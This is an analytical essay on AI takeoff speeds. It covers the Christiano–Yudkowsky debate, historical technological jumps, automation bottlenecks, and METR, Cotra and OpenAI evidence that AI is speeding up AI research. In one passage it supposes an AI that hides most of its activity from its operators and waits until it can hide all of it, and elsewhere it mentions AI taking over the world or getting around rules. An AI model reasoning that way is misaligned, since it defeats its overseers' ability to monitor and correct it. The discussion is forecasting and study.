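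A growing time horizon may also be weak evidence about ordinary work inside a company. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with measurements from OpenAI and Google, all at 80% reliability. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's, which Faisal gives as about 16 minutes, and 41 times as long as Google's, which he gives as about 9 minutes. Part of the gap could come from the choice of tasks. If a fifth of the tasks that employees assign were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any length. A constant gap would leave the growth rate unchanged. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. So smooth, fast growth on checkable tasks doesn't show how fast judgement is improving, or whether it is improving smoothly.

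### How research taste might arrive

The reward for research taste is noisy but graded, so the stall that affects pass-or-fail training applies only partly. Even when none of a model's proposals is a breakthrough, some score slightly better than others. Training can reinforce the habits behind those differences from the start, such as choosing sensible settings or a fair comparison. Noise slows this process but doesn't create a threshold, so these parts of research taste should improve gradually.

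If an ideator proposes a particular kind of bold experiment only once in 1,000 attempts, most groups of ideas won't contain it, and the scores of the other ideas don't measure its value. Mode collapse could remove it before it succeeds often enough to spread. If a better base model or a different objective made it more common, it could spread quickly within one training run.

Whether better taste produces a jump in usefulness depends on how many decisions have to go right. Suppose a project has five engineering steps, each 95% reliable, and one choice of direction. If the model chooses well 20% of the time, 15% of its projects succeed. At 60%, 46% do. Success rises in proportion to taste because only one step is improving. But if a long research programme needs 20 such choices to be right, success again rises steeply, from 12% to 82% as the model goes from choosing well 90% of the time to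 99%. In real research, people can notice a bad choice and go back, which makes skill at interpreting results especially valuable. A model that chooses well 90% of the time and catches half of its mistakes is effectively 95% reliable, which triples its chance of getting through 20 choices, from 12% to 36%.

A jump that comes from a chain of decisions is the easiest to anticipate, because researchers can test the decisions one at a time. The available tests of taste are too coarse to do this well. Baig and colleagues' final test has 92 pairs of proposals, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points. If taste improved by three or four points with each generation of models, the test couldn't reliably distinguish one generation from the next. Researchers might notice the improvement only after it had become large.

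A coming jump would be harder to detect if rewards were sparse, because the success rate stays near zero until shortly before it rises sharply. A lab could look for rare successes by sampling far more ideas from each model. It would need about 3,000 ideas for a 95% chance of seeing a success that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. Testing each idea once on Si and colleagues' small pre-training task would take about 10,000 GPU-hours, and the lab would then have to repeat the most promising runs to check which successes were real.

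## Why do forecasters disagree about a sudden jump?

The available tests of research taste are too coarse to show whether it is about to jump, so forecasters also argue from economics, evolution and the history of technology. The best-known dispute is between Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both think AI could eventually improve itself far faster than people can improve it, but they disagree about how much the world will change before that happens. Christiano argues for a gradual arrival, but Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

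### The slightly worse version

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of any extremely powerful AI first. They will also use it, because it would already be very valuable. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would transform the world but not take it over.

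Christiano defines "gradual" by AI's effect on the world economy. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or 4%. AI's effect on the economy can grow more or less smoothly than its abilities improve.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky accepted that slightly worse AI would come first but denied that its effects would be only slightly smaller. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and got 10% as many transactions. A small gain in ability can also change what it makes sense to do. An AI that can hide 95% of its activity from its operators has a reason to delay acting until it can hide all of it.

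Christiano replied that his claim is about what systems can do, regardless of how much technology they share. Before one AI could improve itself explosively in a day, he argued, an earlier one would have done so in a month. He expects big jumps mainly where few people have been trying, because in a field that attracts billions of dollars, someone has usually taken the easy gains already. AlphaGo, for example, beat the trend in the game of Go when a large company took over from individual programmers, and even that jump was worth only a few years of progress.

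Yudkowsky answered that important inventions often come from small projects outside the main efforts in a crowded field. The Wright brothers accounted for a tiny part of all spending on transport, and many companies were investing in software when a small team built AlphaGo. Competition keeps progress smooth only if investors know which path leads to powerful AI, and he sees no reason to assume they will.

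The evidence on research ideas mostly fits Christiano's view. A mediocre judge of ideas is already worth using because it makes each experiment more productive, and a better judge helps somewhat more. Yudkowsky's objection applies better to long projects that nobody can check along the way, where a slightly worse choice of direction may leave a laboratory with nothing.

### Chimpanzees and chain reactions

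Yudkowsky's main evidence for a jump is human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as people, yet they have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so a small change in design must have produced abilities in many areas at once, including some that evolution had never selected for, such as nuclear engineering. Yudkowsky drew on this history in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) to ask how much extra intelligence a mind would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself.

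Christiano objects that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. A trait that isn't being optimized can change very quickly once it becomes a target or side effect of optimization, but AI developers work on usefulness all the time. If general reasoning is valuable, they will build a weak form of it as soon as they can. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. It explains why AI might follow a different curve from evolution, but doesn't show what that curve is. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo criticized Christiano's reply but became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

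One evolutionary event is weak evidence about a different process. Language models have also developed in a different order from people, acquiring shallow ability in many fields first and depth later. Yudkowsky conceded in 2021 that training by gradient descent leans somewhat in that direction.

Yudkowsky's other argument concerns feedback. Christiano had written that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a small difference can separate the two, as in a nuclear reactor. If a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons and each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, practically none are left after 10,000 generations. If the multiplier is 1.001 instead, there are about 22 million.

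Christiano accepts the feedback but expects it to start slowly. He argues that AI's contribution to AI research will overtake people's when the two are about equally fast. If people take about a year to double AI's abilities, an AI that has just caught up with them should also take about a year, and he sees no reason for it to jump straight to doubling them every ten seconds. He imagines AI doubling the field's speed, then doubling it again after six months and again after three more. If each interval were half as long as the one before, all the remaining doublings would fit into a year. Gradual progress can therefore still end in an explosion, but people would see research accelerating first.

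Christiano allows one exception. He thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people can't or won't use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day they start. The change in policy would cause the jump, without a jump in ability.

### Jumps in the history of technology

Christiano assumes by default that technology usually improves smoothly. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that an AI Impacts project checked 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its previous pace. The project's main record, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015), lists another 53 jumps that were smaller or less certain. Of these, 48 occurred in trends too irregular to predict with confidence.

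| Event | Size of the jump | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | From about 2 times the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about 4,500 | A new source of energy, a huge project and a chain reaction that needs a minimum mass |
| First non-stop flight across the Atlantic | Four times the speed of the fastest liner | Planes had long been getting faster but lacked the range |
| First intercontinental missile | Moscow to New York in about 24 minutes, down from 14 hours | A missile can fly that far only if it is extremely fast |
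| A new ceramic superconductor | Worked at over 90 kelvin, when the record had been about 30 | A new class of materials |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | About five times the weight of any earlier ship | One engineer's ambition |
| The Paris Gun | Shells rose 25 miles, when the record had been about 1 mile | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |

The project found ten large jumps in 37 trends, but it was looking for jumps, so a random selection of trends would probably contain fewer. Many of the trends also cover a long time. If they averaged a century each, someone following a single trend would see a jump of this size about once in 370 years.

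Some of the ten jumps had little effect on the world. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, the Paris Gun was only accurate enough to hit a city, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after about a month. This supports Christiano's view that jumps are more common where few people are competing for something valuable. Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, and they have several features that Yudkowsky expects of powerful AI. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth an enormous effort, and the chain reaction had a threshold.

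The Atlantic flight is perhaps the most useful comparison for research ability. In 1903, the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Planes kept getting faster, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until 1919, when one could fly far enough to cross. Gradual progress in speed and range had produced a sudden jump in the record, which someone following both could have seen coming. Grace makes the same point about missiles. This is a reason to measure each of an AI system's research skills separately, as well as whether it can complete a whole project.

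Whether a change counts as a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a straight line or a steady exponential in size. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve fitted to that acceleration. AI progress has been accelerating too, so two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a new model was a jump if they expected different trends.

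### The last tenth of the work

As the sparse-attention example showed, research can also speed up sharply without a jump in any ability. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl devised for programs that run on several processors at once, explains how. If AI does a share f of the work instantly, people have only 1 − f left to do, so the work goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

This is 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Suppose AI starts by doing none of the original work and takes over another tenth of it each year. The last column adds the fixed waiting time for experiments from that example, which is a fifth of the original total.

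| Year | Share of human work that AI does | Speed without experiments | Speed with experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1× | 1× |
| 5 | 50% | 2× | 1.7× |
| 8 | 80% | 5× | 2.8× |
| 9 | 90% | 10× | 3.6× |
| 9.9 | 99% | 100× | 4.8× |
| 10 | 100% | No limit | 5× |

Without the experiments, the tenth year brings more change than the previous nine combined, even though AI takes over the same amount of work each year. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar pattern in Davidson's forecast, where automation shortens the early stages of AI progress slightly and the late stages a great deal.

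The spike depends on the last tasks being as easy to automate as the first. If AI halves the remaining human work every year, research speed doubles every year, with no sudden jump. Research seems closer to this case, because choosing projects and interpreting surprises are among the tasks AI does worst. The spike also depends on AI doing its share instantly. If AI works ten times as fast as people, research is 5.3 times as fast when 90% of the work is automated, 9.2 times at 99% and 10 times at 100%.

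Christiano adds that a laboratory could leave people out before AI matches them at the final task. Once people improve the output only slightly, the laboratory can save time by accepting slightly worse work without them. Full automation would then end a small benefit from human work rather than remove a severe bottleneck. Yudkowsky points out that people did not leave top-level Go this way, and his point applies to research if a bad choice of direction wastes all the work that follows.

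The shortage of computing power for experiments sets the strict limit in the last column, but better research taste or a change of subject can raise it. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project notes that a company with almost unlimited AI labour could move to research that needs more thinking and less computing. The shortage therefore makes a spike from faster coding unlikely, but does less to prevent one from better research choices.

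### A missing ingredient

Some forecasters expect a jump because they think today's models lack something that original research needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, is sceptical of most such claims because models have overcome one supposed limit after another. He makes exceptions for continual learning, which is the ability to keep learning from one's own work, and for learning from few examples. In late 2025 he thought AI might be far behind people on both, or might catch up within a few years.

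A scientist's research taste improves slightly with each project, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it keeps only what it or its developer writes down. If a developer solved this problem, a model that was already better than any scientist at reading and programming could start to develop taste from its own projects, and its ability to do original research could jump suddenly.

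The best reply is that missing ingredients tend to arrive in weak forms first. Models can already keep notes, search records of earlier experiments and train further on the results. Each is a poor substitute for continual learning, but developers can improve all of them step by step. An earlier missing ingredient did arrive gradually. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that when the group began its scenario in early 2024, Kokotajlo thought models mainly needed training to work through tasks with many steps. METR's measurements show that this ability has since grown quickly but fairly steadily.

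Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* examines how much of the present technology a new method would replace. Current models build on neural networks from the 1950s, modern deep learning from around 2010, the transformer design from 2017, and written reasoning from 2024. If the next step resembles written reasoning, most existing knowledge and equipment will carry over. Christiano says that even the transformer was not a huge jump compared with the gains developers were getting from larger models.

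Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, expects a much larger jump. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that the human brain runs on a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered. He reasons that the instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, and that people have learned farming, science and rocketry with the same basic brain design. An AI that used such a method could learn new skills by itself, without a separate research effort for each one.

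Byrnes guesses that such an AI could train and run on roughly one gaming graphics card, and that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of work. In *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, the same step takes millions of person-years. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could build the system, and tracking progress inside the largest AI companies would provide little warning.

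Byrnes considers the objection that somebody would already have found such a powerful method. He admits that sudden breakthroughs that could have come much earlier are rare in profitable technologies, but says they do happen. For example, people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis is still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and that its proof might turn out to be simple.

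The brain proves that a better learning method is possible, but because it is a finished example, it shows little about how good a first, half-correct version would be. A new method usually needs years of tuning before it beats a mature one, and early successes would attract money and competitors while it was still weak. Byrnes answers with his estimate of 30 person-years or less, but that rests mainly on his belief that the method is simple, and a simple method can still be hard to get working.

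### Slow experiments and slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products, each of which happens at its own pace. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Developers of self-driving cars could not skip slow testing on real roads, however good their software was. On this view, even a sudden advance in AI methods would affect the economy gradually.

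This argument is strong for hospitals and factories but weaker for AI research. An AI company can use its own model the day training finishes, without having to persuade customers or, often, get a regulator's approval. Many experiments run on computers and take minutes. The argument applies better to AI research whose results depend on a large training run that takes months, or on how people use a product.

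Yudkowsky agrees that adoption is slow but thinks this would make the eventual change more abrupt. He points out that designing a vaccine can take a day while getting it to patients takes far longer, so faster design hardly helps. If rules and habits prevent moderately capable AI from changing much, the economy will look normal until an AI is powerful enough to get around them, and the public will have had little warning from the weaker systems.

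### Which predictions have come true

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on, because Yudkowsky's most distinctive predictions concern the very end of the process. They did record different probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind performed at gold-medal level in July 2025, and Christiano agreed that the prediction had come true.

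Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on bursts of engineering effort than on gradual increases in model size. He would give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit for having assigned the medal twice the probability that Christiano did. But he warned that the bet was a poor test of whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had invested in proving theorems.

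Christiano did better on a related forecast. He gave less than a 4% chance to AI solving the hardest IMO problem in any of those years, and the models missed it in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems they did solve were no harder than ones AI could already do. Later events fit Yudkowsky's expectations better. Christiano had predicted that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks, but only 14 months passed between the gold medals and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Benchmark scores rose along a steep trend over that period, so the crossing was very fast but not necessarily a jump.

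Christiano was closer on investment. He expected spending on AI to climb into the trillions before AI became extremely powerful, which Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. In November 2026, Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* that Nvidia had sold $115.8 billion worth of products in a quarter, about 93% of it for data centres. At that rate, this one supplier would sell over $400 billion worth a year. The same report counts against another of Christiano's predictions, that competitors would erode Nvidia's high profit margins. Nvidia kept $65.3 billion of that revenue, or 56%, as profit. One company can evidently stay well ahead for years even when everyone can see the rewards, as Yudkowsky had argued.

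Christiano also predicted that coding assistants would go from bad to slightly less bad, and would speed up programming a great deal before AI transformed the world. This has largely happened, but he underestimated revenue. He suggested that Codex might start below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would give at most $320 million after five years. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put the leading AI companies' total revenue at around $20 billion in late 2025, growing about fourfold a year. That total covers much more than coding, but it suggests smooth exponential growth at a much faster rate than his. Yudkowsky had said he would not be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap, so neither outcome could have counted against him.

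The prediction about world output hasn't been settled, and Christiano's side of it may turn out wrong even if AI improves smoothly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that AI can grow steadily for years while it is too small a part of the economy to affect the total. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. In less than three years, world output would begin to double within a single year, after growing by only about two-thirds over the previous four years. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues forecast fully automated research in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, which would leave little time for output to double over four years first. A year earlier, Lifland had not expected even fully automated coding until about 2032. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth in a year, clearly due to AI, would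 look like the start of Christiano's scenario.

Byrnes's view has changed slightly. In Doom Debates' *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, recorded in February 2026, he stopped saying that language models would "plateau". He compared them to chess programs, which keep getting better at chess without learning to do everything else. He also said that, if pressed on what he had guessed earlier, he would have to admit some surprise at how much they could do. He still expected them to struggle most with problems unlike anything in their training data.

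Mathematical results from autumn 2026 count against part of Byrnes's argument. He had expected language models to help find the next learning method only as tools, much as search engines do. But a Claude model, with no human input, found the core of an algorithm that experts had failed to find for 27 years, and AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used as an example of a stubborn problem. Proofs are unusually easy to check, so he could still be right about other kinds of work. His original test was whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

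The most important disagreement about automated research is over what will come just before it. Christiano predicts a period in which people and AI together advance AI at least twice as fast as people could alone, and says he will have been wrong if human bottlenecks prevent it. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful prototype could appear without such a period, because earlier versions would not have been useful enough for large companies to adopt.

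## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic may already be close to the twofold speed-up that Christiano expects before AI becomes extremely powerful. On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. But AI could double the pace of progress without having any original ideas, just by letting people test theirs sooner.

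### What METR saw at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study took about two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing, AI use and the training of new models. Anthropic also shared benchmark scores for models it had not released. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for the data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

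The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
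| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the second row is wider because an index of ability has no natural unit. Whether ten points near the top represent as much progress as ten points lower down depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Most of the alternative assumptions METR tried fit the data about equally well.

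METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4×. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

The index alone therefore can't establish that progress has doubled, and METR's judgement rests partly on other evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR's team was not unanimous, and METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

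METR also warned that it might be overstating the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the doubling might apply only to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. These tasks are the easiest to train on, so AI could improve faster at them than at other tasks even if nothing about research had changed.

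### One step or a faster trend

An average over one year can't distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting increase in the pace of progress. If Anthropic had gained eleven months' worth of progress overnight and spent the rest of the year at its old pace, it would also have made about 1.9 years of progress in twelve months. Only later models can reveal the difference, because they should improve at the old rate after a one-time jump but keep pulling further ahead of the old trend if the pace has increased for good.

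Some of those later points are Anthropic's unreleased models. METR could place them on the same timeline as the others by using the date when most employees got access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could reasonably suggest a step at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress, but that the internal models rule this out. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7× in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9×.

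That is too confident for so few models, but the direction is right. METR also found that the unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump, and dprkay's re-analysis of the same index favoured a jump followed by a steeper slope. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, though, which makes any later trend look steeper.

Progress at Anthropic therefore seems to have sped up, perhaps starting with a sudden jump. The size of the change still surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

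### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out one alternative explanation, that Anthropic was increasing its training compute faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI's help they now try far more of them.

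Those additional experiments need chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore attributes much of the speedup to research compute, which is used to try out ideas before training the finished model. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more research compute. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this added compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

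A rough calculation shows how. Tadepalli borrows a model from Greenblatt in which the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the combined gain, counted in doublings. If that combined gain makes up METR's 80% of the acceleration, 44% of the whole acceleration comes from AI's labour and 36% from the extra chips.

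The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them more useful, AI is still an indirect cause of that 36%. Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is more informative about whether limits on computing power would slow research down, while METR's is more informative about whether progress would have sped up without AI.

### Anthropic's own threshold

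Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research, and automation must be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

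According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 described research as significantly faster with AI's help, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just under a twofold speedup. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

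METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The public report's phrase "not yet twice as fast" was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it that the figure was 1.97.

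At the start of November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Under the policy, an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. The announcement is therefore evidence of what Anthropic's staff expect, but only weak evidence that AI had already doubled the pace. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

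### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

Cotra also worked out how much more productive AI would have to make researchers to double the overall pace. As in the sparse-attention example, researchers' productivity has to rise by a larger factor than the overall pace does.

Cotra first separates algorithms from training compute, since researchers improve only the algorithms. Suppose the two used to contribute equally, each adding one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units a year to four and training compute still adds one, algorithms must add three, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, it must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

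Her second step separates labour from experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of research compute. With no extra compute, doubling the rate of progress then takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes a growing amount of labour. Human staff can't grow that fast, so AI has to make up the difference. With this adjustment, she guesses that the necessary uplift is about 10.

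Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams duplicate work and wait for one another. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring more people, however many it hired.

The result depends heavily on the starting value for the acceleration. The table shows her first two steps for several starting values, assuming that algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

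| Overall acceleration | Algorithmic progress | Uplift if labour and research compute matter equally | Uplift if labour has a weight of only 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× | 4.8× |
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 7.1× |
| 1.9× | 2.8× | 7.8× | 31× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× | 214× |

METR would not be surprised by a speedup of 1.3× or 3×, but the required uplift is almost ten times larger at 3× than at 1.3×. Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 and 0.45 change Cotra's range only slightly, from 4–9 to 3.5–7.4. A much lower weight for labour would make the required uplift implausibly large, which would mean that something besides AI had contributed to the speedup.

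Some evidence from OpenAI suggests that compute is scarce. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and over the following week the computing power allocated to them in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%. OpenAI says researchers moved enough work to other models to offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had other uses for the chips, as we would expect if they had more experiments to run than machines could handle. This is evidence against treating experiments as a minor input, though it doesn't show exactly how much compute matters.

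Extra research compute would lower the uplift required from AI. In the version with equal weights, a company that doubled its research compute beyond the old trend would need an uplift of 2 to 4.5 instead of 4 to 9.

Diminishing returns are the hardest part to estimate. Suppose research compute triples and staff doubles every year, and that this growth used to be just enough to keep algorithmic progress steady. If algorithmic progress then runs at 2.5 times its old pace, the uplift needed to sustain it starts at about 6, then rises to 10 after two months and 24 after six. Cotra's figure of 10 would fit only if AI had been driving progress at this pace for a couple of months, or if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly than this example assumes.

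Cotra notes that her result matches informal polls of Anthropic's employees, taken by emoji vote on Slack in October. On average, they estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. This agreement is weak support for her result, because reasonable assumptions give anything from 3 to 25.

### Why lines of code and opinions mislead

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its earlier experiments explain why. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned tasks on open-source software to be done with or without AI. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

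AI tools have improved a lot since then, and measuring their effect has become harder. METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025 but concluded that its data were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The developers who benefit most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the results probably understate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered.

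Surveys avoid that problem, but their results depend on how the questions are worded. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. People finish tasks sooner, but they would not have bothered with some of those tasks before. Anthropic's February risk report used a survey of its own staff as evidence, and METR (2026) objected that the survey's sample, questions and framing made it nearly useless for judging the overall risk.

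Code seems more objective because a computer can count it. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a METR note from July, the researcher Thomas Kwa estimated what this implies for labour uplift. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic model then gives an uplift of

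8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The figure barely changes with the assumption about how coding relates to the rest of the work.

| How coding relates to other work | Speed of coding | Time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is of little use without the other | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Intermediate | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| Each can largely replace the other | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

In the first row, researchers soon have all the code they can use and move to other work, so total output could have grown eightfold only if coding had become extremely fast. In the last row, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speedup would produce the same growth. The two effects roughly cancel out.

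All of these figures assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In the 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Dividing by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Researchers also write code they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for following long-running agents and a complete re-analysis of a project's statistics to check one number. Some people may also be writing more code because it has become more fun.

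Kwa nevertheless thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably above 2 and estimates it at about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. Part of Kwa's argument is that AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, so AI's wordier style can't explain most of the later rise to 8 times.

Applying Cotra's steps in reverse to the 2.5 figure gives an overall acceleration of about 1.3, the bottom of the range that METR considers plausible. The code figures are from the spring and METR's estimate is from October, so better AI models could explain some of the gap, but coding alone can't easily explain all of it. In the intermediate version of Kwa's model, a tenfold uplift from coding alone would require a hundredfold increase in code. Even if Anthropic's code output had doubled again to 16 times the old level, a tenfold uplift would still require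 its researchers to do everything else about six times as fast. So either the true uplift is well below 10, or AI already helps with much more than writing code.

### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. The median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth over $7,000. In November, OpenAI put the median at $2,400.

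Some of an agent's workday goes into failed attempts and work that nobody needed, so it isn't equivalent to a person's. Success rates are more informative. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. Success also depended on the kind of work, and was far higher for monitoring training runs than for serving code.

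Longer tasks usually need a person's help. In the six months before the September account, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was unclear. The omitted tasks are likely to be the ones that call for research taste, so these rates mainly describe engineering.

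OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's catalogue of tasks in AI research. Every category grew between January and August. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew especially fast. Attendance fell at some teams' regular sessions for helping colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of the output.

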